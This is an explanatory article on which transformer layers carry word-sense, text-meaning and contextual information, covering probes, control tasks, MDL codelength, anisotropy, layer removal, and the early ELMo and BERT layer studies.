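# Which transformer layers carry semantic and contextual information, and how layers are combined in practice

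## What is a layer's representation, and what do "semantic" and "contextual" mean?

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each word or word piece. It is the standard design for large language models. The model updates every vector at each layer and uses the vectors from the final layer to predict words. Engineers use the vectors from intermediate layers to compare texts, search documents or guide image generators, and researchers study them to find out what a model encodes about language. Both groups have to decide which layer to take the vectors from.

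### From a phrase to a grid of vectors

*Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "the bank of the river" as an example in its study of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The model first splits the phrase into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Here each word can count as one token. The model then looks up each of the five tokens in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. In the version of Llama 2 studied, each row holds 4,096 numbers.

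These looked-up vectors are layer 0. At this point the two occurrences of "the" have exactly the same vector, since nothing in the table depends on the neighbouring words. (Llama 2 brings in word order later. Older models such as BERT add a position vector at layer 0, so there the two copies differ by position and nothing else.)

The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, 32 of them in this version of Llama 2. Each block has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention lets a token draw on other tokens. From each token's vector the block computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of token $j$, turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function does this), and adds up the values with those weights:

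$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A block runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and projects their combined output back to the full length of 4,096. The feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Attention is the only part of the block that takes in information from other tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

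Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds something to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the vector for a token after block $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\mathrm{FFN}}$$

where the two added terms come from attention and from the feed-forward network. This $h_\ell$ is the hidden state of the token at layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream: at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever one block adds stays in the sum unless a later block adds something that cancels it. Neighbouring layers therefore have very similar hidden states, and a difference of one layer rarely matters as much as a difference of ten.

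After the last block, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a model that predicts the next word, the final vector at "river" gives the probabilities for the word after "the bank of the river".

The hidden states form a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. For these five words in Llama 2, the grid has 33 rows, counting layer 0, so it contains 165 hidden states, or about 676,000 numbers. A layer's representation of the phrase is one row of the grid.

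Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers. Layer 8 is a quarter of the way up a model with 32 blocks but two thirds of the way up one with 12. Papers also count layers differently. Liu and colleagues describe BERT-large as having 25 layers because they include the embeddings, while others count only its 24 blocks, so a reader who copies a layer number from a paper can easily be off by one.

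### Four things that "semantic" and "contextual" can mean

Researchers use "semantic" for several properties of hidden states, and a layer that works well for one can work badly for another.

*General word meaning* is what a word contributes across all its uses. Older methods such as word2vec stored only this, as one fixed vector per word. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, gives the example of "bear", whose noun and verb have unrelated meanings but share one vector, which training places somewhere between the two. Layer 0 of a transformer has the same limitation.

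*Word sense* is the meaning a word has in a particular sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, distinguish "bank" as a financial institution from "bank" as a sloping mound. The usual test is Word-in-Context (WiC), where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

*Text meaning* belongs to a sentence or document as a whole. Pooling combines the text's token vectors into one vector to represent that meaning. Two common methods are averaging the vectors and taking the vector of a single token, such as the special marker at the start of every BERT input. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) measures how well the pooled vectors work for classification, retrieval, clustering and similarity.

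*Facts supplied by the context* are true only within a particular text. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", a sentence from Jurafsky and Martin, "it" refers to the chicken. Replacing "tired" with "wide" makes "it" refer to the road. A model needs such facts to continue the text sensibly, but they aren't in any dictionary entry for "it".

"Contextual" is an even looser term. A hidden state is contextual if it changes with the surrounding words, and that change may reflect only which word is adjacent. So the fact that a layer's vectors vary greatly with context is not by itself evidence that the layer separates word senses.

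### Encoders, decoders and words that come too late

In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to the whole input. In a decoder such as Llama or GPT, a causal mask limits each token to attending to itself and earlier tokens. Before the softmax, the mask sets the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. An encoder performs the same computation without the mask.

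The mask can keep a decoder's hidden state at a word from reflecting the word's sense. Liu and colleagues compare "the bank of the river" with "the bank to save money". When a decoder processes "bank", it can use only the tokens "the" and "bank", which are the same in both phrases. The hidden state at "bank" is therefore identical in both at every layer, however large or well trained the model, so no choice of layer can recover the sense from it. The hidden state at "river" can combine the two words, because "river" can attend back to "bank". The problem also doesn't arise when the clue comes first, as in Jurafsky and Martin's example "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank".

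Liu and colleagues measured how much this lowers accuracy on the 1,400 test pairs of WiC, where guessing scores 50%. They compared the target word's vectors in the two sentences by cosine similarity and answered "same meaning" above a threshold. When each sentence was given once, the best layer of Llama 2 reached 63.6%. Accuracy rose to 68.1% when they repeated each sentence and took the vector from the second copy, which has the complete sentence to its left. It reached 72.7% when they prompted for the word's meaning "in one word" and took the vector from the colon at the end of the prompt. BERT-large, which has no causal mask, scored 71.0%.

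Missing context explains little of why Llama 2 did worse on verbs than on nouns. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to verbs having too little text before them, since 19.2% of the target verbs open their sentence, against 14.3% of the nouns. If that were the main cause, repeating the sentence should have closed most of the gap, but it narrowed only from 8.1 points to 7.1.

Encoders and decoders usually differ in their training objective as well, that is, in the task from which they learn:

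- Masked-word prediction hides some tokens and trains the model to restore them from the words on both sides. For BERT, Google's researchers selected 15% of the tokens, replaced most of them with a mask marker or a random word, and left a tenth of the selection unchanged.
- Next-token prediction trains a decoder to assign a high probability to the token that follows, at every position in the text. It needs the causal mask, because without it the answer would be part of the input.
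- State-space models, such as Mamba, work without attention: they carry a state of fixed size through the text and update it at each token. They also have stacked layers, so they produce the same kind of grid, and their usual left-to-right form shares the decoder's lack of later context.
- Diffusion language models, in their common masked form, begin with a text full of masked positions and fill them in over several passes. In one such model, *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces two kinds of early hidden state, which hold the token itself at visible positions and the gathered context at masked ones.

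### Why a deeper layer need not be a more abstract one

Transformers are trained to make predictions, and the last layers have to prepare them. The layers therefore don't simply progress from spelling through grammar to meaning, with the richest representation at the top. In a decoder, the prediction is about the next word, not the one the model has just read. Jurafsky and Martin describe the residual stream as representing the current token in the earlier blocks and usually the following token in the highest ones.

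Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, tested how much the training objective affects a model's representations. They trained transformers with the same architecture, data and starting parameters on three tasks: next-word prediction, masked-word prediction and translation. They then estimated the mutual information between hidden states and input tokens, which measures how much information a hidden state carries about the identity of its input token. To do so, they collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped their vectors into 10,000 clusters at each layer.

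In the next-word model, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next one grew. In the masked-word model, information about the current token fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers, where the model reconstructs the token. The translation encoder, whose top layer does not predict anything directly, lost much less of the current token's information. Only the task differed between the models, so it must account for the three patterns. The estimates are rough because, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge, mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with so many dimensions. They also used canonical correlation analysis, which supported the same two phases in the masked-word model.

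Studies of larger decoders also describe a late phase devoted to output. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises a four-phase proposal in which the model joins word pieces, builds features, combines them into candidate next tokens, and finally suppresses what is irrelevant to the prediction. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that predictions read from early layers favour frequent words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. The paper attributes the early guesses to a lack of contextual information. That may be too strong, because an early hidden state could already contain the context in a form that a next-token readout fails to pick up.

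Some researchers now exclude the first and last layers from their analysis. For example, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) follows hidden states through eight trained models but omits the embedding layer and the final block because both are closely tied to the vocabulary.

In several models from 2026, a layer number is harder to interpret for another reason: the single running vector has gone. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream with several parallel vectors per token, which the model updates together:

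$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell)$$

$X_\ell$ stacks the parallel vectors, $A_\ell$ merges them into one input for the layer $F_\ell$, $C_\ell$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_\ell$ mixes them with one another. Getting one vector per token therefore requires picking a stream or merging them. The choice can matter a good deal, because the streams can differ widely within a single layer. In the two-stream diffusion model mentioned above, one stream receives nearly all the updates through the middle layers while the other stays close to its early state.

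Other models replace the plain sum. When every layer adds its output with equal weight, the hidden state grows and each layer's share of it shrinks, a problem that the developers of the Kimi models call dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Their remedy, Attention Residuals, gives each layer a weighted sum of earlier outputs as its input. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a version of this method and computes the weights separately for each token. In such models, "the representation at layer 20" could refer to the layer's input or its output, and these can be quite different vectors.

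### What depends on the choice

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. Researchers who probe the wrong layer can get a false negative. For example, a probe on a decoder's last layer may detect little information about a word's sense even though earlier layers represented it clearly.

A search index stores one vector per document and compares it with the vector of each query, so the layer those vectors come from affects every result. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the layers of several models on 32 MTEB tasks and found that in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one. Switching layers later means encoding the whole collection again, because vectors from different layers are not interchangeable.

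A text encoder passes its vectors to another system, such as an image generator, which learns to work with the layer it gets. Using an earlier layer takes less computation, since a developer who stops at layer 16 of 32 can leave out half the blocks.

Li describes the last or second-to-last layer as the typical choice for BERT, while Jurafsky and Martin describe averaging or summing the last four layers. Both defaults suit a model whose top layers reconstruct the current word. A decoder's top layers help predict the next word instead, which is a good reason to test these defaults before using them with a decoder.

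## How do researchers measure what a layer encodes?

Researchers compare layers by scoring each one on how well it encodes the same property, such as a word's sense or part of speech. Several methods can produce this score, and the choice of method can change which layer scores highest.

### Linear probes

The most common method is the linear probe, which researchers in language processing and in computer vision introduced independently in 2016. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, froze a trained image model and fitted a separate classifier to the output of each layer. For a hidden state $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the probe computes

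$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

which gives a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ and leaves the model alone. With a language model, a researcher runs labelled text through the model, stores the hidden state of each labelled word at every layer, trains one probe per layer on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. Plotting accuracy against depth gives a layer curve.

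In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer tested. A probe measures how accessible information is, so the lower error doesn't mean that the deeper layers held more information about the image. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it can rearrange or lose information but can't add any. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person can spot the lion only in the picture.

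In a transformer, the limit holds for a whole row of the grid, but a single token's hidden state can gain information from other tokens through attention. A rising curve for a word's sense can therefore mean either that the hidden state has taken in context or that information already present has become easier to extract.

A linear probe can miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly, so some researchers use a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more hidden layers. But a flexible probe can learn the task itself. If a hidden state identifies its word, the probe can memorise from enough examples that "river" is a noun. It could do the same with a plain list of words, so high accuracy would show little about the language model.

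### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real ones, and used that tag every time the word appeared, so "river" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

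"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent layers rather than transformer layers. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

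The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, so the probe can rely on it more. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the ability to recover the exact word from a hidden state fluctuates from layer to layer. Because this shortcut doesn't simply fade with depth, researchers have to run the control at every layer.

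Low selectivity doesn't show that a property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it as inconclusive, since the probe may have exploited something unrelated to the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) goes further and questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its own method, which prompts the language model for the label, reached 74.5% on a control task, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but the other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection seems right for Hewitt and Liang's design, because the random tags depend on word identity, which hidden states encode.

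A control is useful only if it accounts for the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average for the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

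Subtracting a shuffled control can also change which layers score best. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) predicted 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or pleasant people find them, from the hidden states of ten models. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. As a control, they shuffled the values among the words, then subtracted the resulting $R^2$ from the real one to get a score called selectivity. But they tested each probe on words it had not seen in training, where memorising can't help, so the control $R^2$ was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01. Subtracting it raised every score, and the increase was largest for the layers where the probe overfitted the shuffled values most. In the encoders, the last fifth of the layers held 29.7% of the best layers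 by raw $R^2$ but only 7.4% by selectivity, a large disagreement that a paper can hide by reporting only one of the scores.

### Minimum description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to learn a task from a layer, as well as how accurate the probe ends up. They imagine a sender who has the hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender has to transmit all the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, this works as follows:

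1. The two agree on a probe, its starting weights and a training procedure.
2. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without any prediction. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
3. Both train the probe on the labels sent so far, so both have the same probe.
4. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits.
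5. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat until none remain.

The total number of bits is the codelength, an estimate of the minimum description length (MDL). Researchers calculate it without transmitting anything, by training the probe on growing portions of the data and adding up its losses on the portions that follow. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled it at each step.

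Suppose there are 1,000 labels of 4 classes. Without a probe each label costs 2 bits, so the whole set needs 2,000 bits. The sender transmits the first 100 labels this way, for 200 bits. A probe trained on them predicts the next 400 well enough that they cost 0.3 bits each, or 120 in total. After retraining on all 500, the last 500 cost 0.16 bits each, or 80. The codelength is 400 bits. Compression compares it with the cost of sending the labels uncoded:

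$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\mathrm{MDL}} = \frac{2000}{400} = 5$$

A probe that always gives the four classes equal probability has a compression of 1. A probe that has to memorise predicts poorly until it has seen a lot of data, which makes the code longer even if its final accuracy is high.

Voita and Titov's results on ELMo show the advantage of codelength over accuracy. At layer 0, an MLP probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the codelength was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Of ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, but none had a shorter codelength for them. The accuracy ranking of ELMo's first and second layers also changed with the random seed, while their codelengths remained clearly different.

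However, the first layer had the shorter codelength (96 kilobits against 115), while the second had the higher selectivity, as defined by Hewitt and Liang. Codelength reflects how easily a probe learns the tags from a layer using any cue, including word identity, whereas selectivity subtracts what the probe could achieve by memorising words. A probe with a short codelength may therefore be relying on word identity, so MDL probing still benefits from a control task.

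Compression is also hard to compare between tasks, because a probe can score higher just by learning which labels are common. If 90% of the labels in a two-class task are the same, a probe that predicts those proportions without using the hidden states needs about 0.47 bits per label instead of 1, which is already a compression of 2.1. Differences between layers on the same task are therefore safer evidence than the absolute score.

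### Comparing vectors by cosine similarity

Some tests avoid training a probe at all. They compare hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The threshold test that Liu and colleagues ran on Word-in-Context pairs uses no probe that could memorise the task. But every dimension counts in proportion to its size, so a few very large ones can outweigh the rest.

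In many transformers, token vectors are anisotropic, meaning they tend to point in similar directions. Researchers usually measure anisotropy as the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found values of 0.10 to 0.13 for two older kinds of fixed word vector, but 0.98 at layer 11 of XLNet, a 12-layer language model from 2019. One of the layer's 768 dimensions accounted for more than 99% of that similarity. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. Two tokens that both had the value 180 in that dimension would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even if their other 767 values were unrelated, as long as those values were in the typical range.

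Timkey and van Schijndel found that the large dimensions determine which pairs of tokens look similar, as well as raising the similarities overall. After they removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. A researcher could correct for a constant value by adjusting the similarity threshold, but that would not correct for this effect.

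Their remedy is to standardise each dimension. At every layer, a researcher computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of dimension $i$ over a large sample of text, and replaces each value $x_i$ with

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

so that all dimensions have the same spread. Subtracting the mean alone is not always enough, because a dimension with a very large spread still dominates. It failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

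Timkey and van Schijndel compared the corrected similarities with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardising improved the match at nearly every layer of the four models, except for the early layers of BERT. Before the correction, the late layers matched the ratings much worse than the middle layers did. Afterwards they matched them as well or better. The measure therefore caused the late decline, at least for general word meaning in these small models. A linear probe is less exposed to this problem because it can give a small weight to a dimension with large values, so if a probe also finds a late decline, it probably has another cause.

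Similarity scores from newer decoders also need correction. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that the similarity between random words rises sharply at the second layer of Llama models and then falls. Without correction, that rise could be mistaken for a sudden change in how the model represents meaning.

Another solution is to leave the vectors unchanged and measure which similarities are unusual. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), researchers looked for places where one layer of a Llama model partly undoes what the previous layer added. To decide how negative the cosine between two layers' additions had to be to count as a correction, they compared adjacent layers on different tokens, where no correction could occur. These cosines averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.033, so the cut-off of −0.1 was about three standard deviations below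 the mean.

### Testing pooled vectors on MTEB

Researchers can test how well each layer's output works for tasks such as search and classification using the MTEB benchmark. For each layer, they pool the hidden states for a text into a single vector, then evaluate these vectors as they would those from a finished embedding model. Skean and colleagues compared layers this way and also used measures that need no labels, such as prompt entropy.

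The benchmark combines methods that have different weaknesses. For classification, it trains a simple classifier on the vectors, much like a probe. For similarity and retrieval, it usually compares vectors by cosine similarity, so anisotropy can lower a layer's score on these tasks while barely affecting classification. Scores also depend on the pooling method, so a layer that does badly when its vectors are averaged over all tokens might do well when only the last token's vector is used.

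An MTEB score also can't replace a test of word meaning. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) makes this point about Skean and colleagues' study, which used general embedding benchmarks rather than tests of ambiguous words. Comparing the best layer with the last one slightly favors the best, because the highest of 33 noisy scores will tend to beat any single one of them even if all the layers are equally good. Choosing the layer on one set of data and scoring it on another removes this advantage.

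### Summarising a layer curve

Papers often reduce a layer curve to one number, its centre of gravity. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, introduced it for scalar mixing weights, and Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, applied it to compression. It is the average layer index, with each layer weighted by its score $c^{(\ell)}$:

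$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, c^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} c^{(\ell)}}$$

A high centre suggests that the deeper layers score better. If all the layers from 0 to 12 have the same score, the score cancels out and the centre is $(0+1+\dots+12)/13 = 78/13 = 6$, whether the layers encode the property perfectly or not at all. Real curves also have centres close to 6, because even the worst layer usually scores well above zero.

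The scores that Fayyaz and colleagues report for coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, show how strong this pull is. They tested three 12-layer models with different training objectives:

| Model | Best layer | Centre of gravity | Centre after subtracting the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 9 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| BERT | 9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| ELECTRA | 10 | 6.8 | 8.3 |

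All three curves peak at layer 9 or 10, but their centres lie between 6.1 and 6.8. A gap of half a layer between two centres can therefore come from a substantial difference between the curves or from a little noise. Subtracting the lowest layer's score from all the others, as Tikhomirova and Wulff do, removes much of the bias towards the middle layers. The order of the models stays the same here, and the distance between XLNet and ELECTRA grows from 0.7 to 1.8 layers.

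When a curve is nearly flat, the subtraction leaves little except noise, and the centre can land almost anywhere. Even a reliable centre does not show the shape of the curve, since one peak in the middle and two equal peaks at the ends give the same value. The full curve is therefore worth printing alongside the centre.

### Removing layers to see what the model uses

All the methods so far measure what someone can extract from a layer, which the model itself may not use. Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it, and that failing to find one doesn't prove it is absent. In Timkey and van Schijndel's study, for example, the large dimensions dominated cosine similarity, but setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the model's predictions.

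Testing whether a model uses a layer's output requires changing the model. In layer removal, a researcher skips one block, so the residual stream passes to the next block unchanged, and measures how far performance drops. Repeating this for each block gives another kind of layer curve.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from several decoders, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They first measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, using three scoring methods. Two were based on which answer the model assigned the highest probability, without generating text. Under these, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. The third had the model generate text until it reached an answer, and there removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops.

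A likely reason is that generation gives errors more chances to affect the result. A damaged model can get a multiple-choice question right just by assigning the correct option the highest likelihood, but a written answer depends on many tokens in a row. If each of 100 tokens had a 99% chance of being acceptable, and the chances were independent, all 100 would be acceptable only 37% of the time.

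Song and colleagues then compared tasks:

- On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, removing early layers cost Llama 3.1 8B up to 30 percentage points of accuracy. Removing middle or late layers changed little.
- On a key-value lookup task, the first few layers again mattered most, with losses of up to 80 points. Beyond them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.
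- On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the losses were smaller, at up to 6 points, but continued into the middle layers.
- On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems with written solutions, removing middle or deep layers caused sharp drops. In Qwen3-8B, layers 6, 23 and 35 were among the most important, with losses of more than 50 points in the worst cases.

They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. The scoring method changed along with the task, which weakens the evidence for this contrast. They scored the first three tasks by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, and on MMLU, changing only the scoring method had extended the damage from the early layers to the whole depth of the model. Scoring the lookup task by generation as well would help show whether the task or the scoring method explains the difference.

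The results of removing a layer can be hard to interpret. Every later block depends on the first few, so removing an early one gives the rest of the model inputs unlike those it was trained on. A large drop in performance shows that the model needs the layer, but the ability being tested may still reside elsewhere. A small drop can also mislead, because other layers may compensate for the missing one.

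Interventions on part of a layer avoid some of the disruption. Song and colleagues removed single attention heads and found that a few heads in layer 35 of Qwen3-8B accounted for most of the damage on GSM8K. They also swapped parts between the original Llama 3.1 8B and a version distilled for reasoning, which means it was trained on a stronger model's outputs. Putting the original's attention output matrix into one layer of the distilled model lowered its GSM8K score by up to 6 points. Swaps in the early and middle layers caused the losses, while later layers were comparatively stable.

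## What did the early studies of ELMo and BERT find?

In 2018 and 2019, researchers reported that the layers of a language model handle word forms, grammar and meaning in roughly that order. The idea started with work on ELMo and spread through studies of BERT. Later work found faults in the measurements behind it and supports only a looser version.

### ELMo's weighted sum of layers

Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. ELMo contains two recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. One reads left to right and learns to predict the next word, while the other reads right to left and learns to predict the previous one. Each network has two layers, and ELMo joins the vectors from both directions at each layer. In "the bank of the river", the right-to-left network has already read "river" when it reaches "bank",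 so ELMo's vector for "bank" can reflect that later word, unlike a decoder's. Layer 0 is a vector computed from the word's spelling, so it is the same wherever the word appears.

Earlier systems of this kind passed only the top layer to the network that performed the task. Peters and colleagues passed on a weighted sum of all three layers instead. For word $k$ it is

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{L} s_j\, h_{k,j}, \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{w_j}}{\sum_i e^{w_i}}$$

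Here $h_{k,j}$ is the word's vector at layer $j$. The weights $s_j$ are the softmax of learned numbers $w_j$. For example, if $w = (0, 1, 0)$, the weights are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The factor $\gamma$ scales the whole sum. ELMo itself stays frozen while the task network learns $\gamma$ and the three values of $w$ along with its own parameters. This weighted sum is called the scalar mix, and it adds only four parameters.

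Training depended on the scaling factor. When Peters and colleagues left it out and used only the top layer, their system for textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) did much worse than the same system without ELMo, and training failed completely for semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom). They also found that the values in different layers had different distributions, and they sometimes applied layer normalisation to each layer before weighting it. Their best entailment system used this step, but their best systems for question answering and coreference did not.

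To find out what the mix added, they compared it with the top layer alone and with an almost plain average. They obtained the average by penalising large values of $w$, because when every $w_j$ is close to zero the softmax gives every layer about the same weight. These are the scores on development data:

| Task | Without ELMo | Top layer only | Near-average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
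| Question answering (SQuAD) | 80.8 | 84.7 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Textual entailment (SNLI) | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.6 | 84.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |

Most of ELMo's improvement came from using contextual vectors at all. Averaging the layers added 0.2 to 0.5 points over using only the top layer, and learning the weights added another 0.2. That last gain is about as large as the variation between random seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.17 across five runs on the entailment test set. The comparison also didn't include a system that used only layer 1, which received the most weight when ELMo was added at the bottom of the task network. We therefore know that a mix of layers beat the top layer, but not whether it beat the best single layer.

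Peters and colleagues also tested ELMo's two upper layers separately. For word sense, they averaged the vectors for each sense in a labelled corpus, then gave each test word the sense with the nearest average. Layer 2 scored 69.0 and layer 1 scored 67.4, while always choosing the first sense listed in the dictionary scored 65.9. For parts of speech, they trained a linear classifier, and layer 1 did better, with 97.3% against 96.8% for layer 2. CoVe, an older set of vectors taken from a translation model, showed the same pattern. Peters and colleagues concluded that lower layers represent syntax better and higher layers represent meaning better.

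The differences are small, and the learned weights fit the conclusion poorly. The weights favoured layer 1 most strongly for coreference and question answering, even though both tasks depend on meaning. This may be because the task networks had their own recurrent layers, which could compute context.

### A pipeline inside BERT

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones identified names, assigned semantic roles and resolved coreference. Tenney and colleagues tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order.

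They used a set of tests called edge probing. The probe receives the vectors of one or two marked spans of a sentence and has to predict a label. It can't see the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context must come from the span's own vectors. There were eight tasks (several of the examples below come from Fayyaz and colleagues, who reused some of them):

- Part of speech: whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on.
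- Constituents: what type of phrase a span forms.
- Dependencies: that "me" is the object of "help" in "it will help me".
- Entities: that "the special Olympics" is an event.
- Semantic roles: that "to see if they were fine" gives the purpose of "called".
- Coreference: that "you" and "Tony" are the same person in "Thank you very much, Tony".
- Semantic proto-roles: properties of a participant, such as whether it acted deliberately.
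- Relations: that "space" is the destination in "sends names into space".

Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. For one, they trained a probe on a scalar mix of all the layers and computed the centre of gravity of the weights. The other, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The probe at step 0 gets only layer 0, the probe at step 1 gets a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain at layer $\ell$ is the amount by which the score rises when that layer joins the mix, and the expected layer is the average layer index weighted by the gains:

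$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}^{(\ell)} - \mathrm{Score}^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

Suppose a probe on a three-block model scores 80 with layer 0 alone, then 90, 94 and 95 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The gains are 10, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is $(1\cdot 10 + 2\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 1)/15 = 1.4$. The expected layer indicates how many layers deep a probe's input must go before the probe can do the task. The mixing weights instead indicate which layers the probe uses when all of them are available.

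Tenney and colleagues reported that parts of speech consistently came first, in the lower layers, followed by parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. The separation between the tasks was modest. In BERT-large, which has 24 blocks, the centres of gravity of the layer weights for all eight tasks lay between 11.7 and 15.8, and equal weights on every layer would give 12. The probes for proto-roles and relations spread their weights almost evenly, so these two semantic tasks had no clear place in the model.

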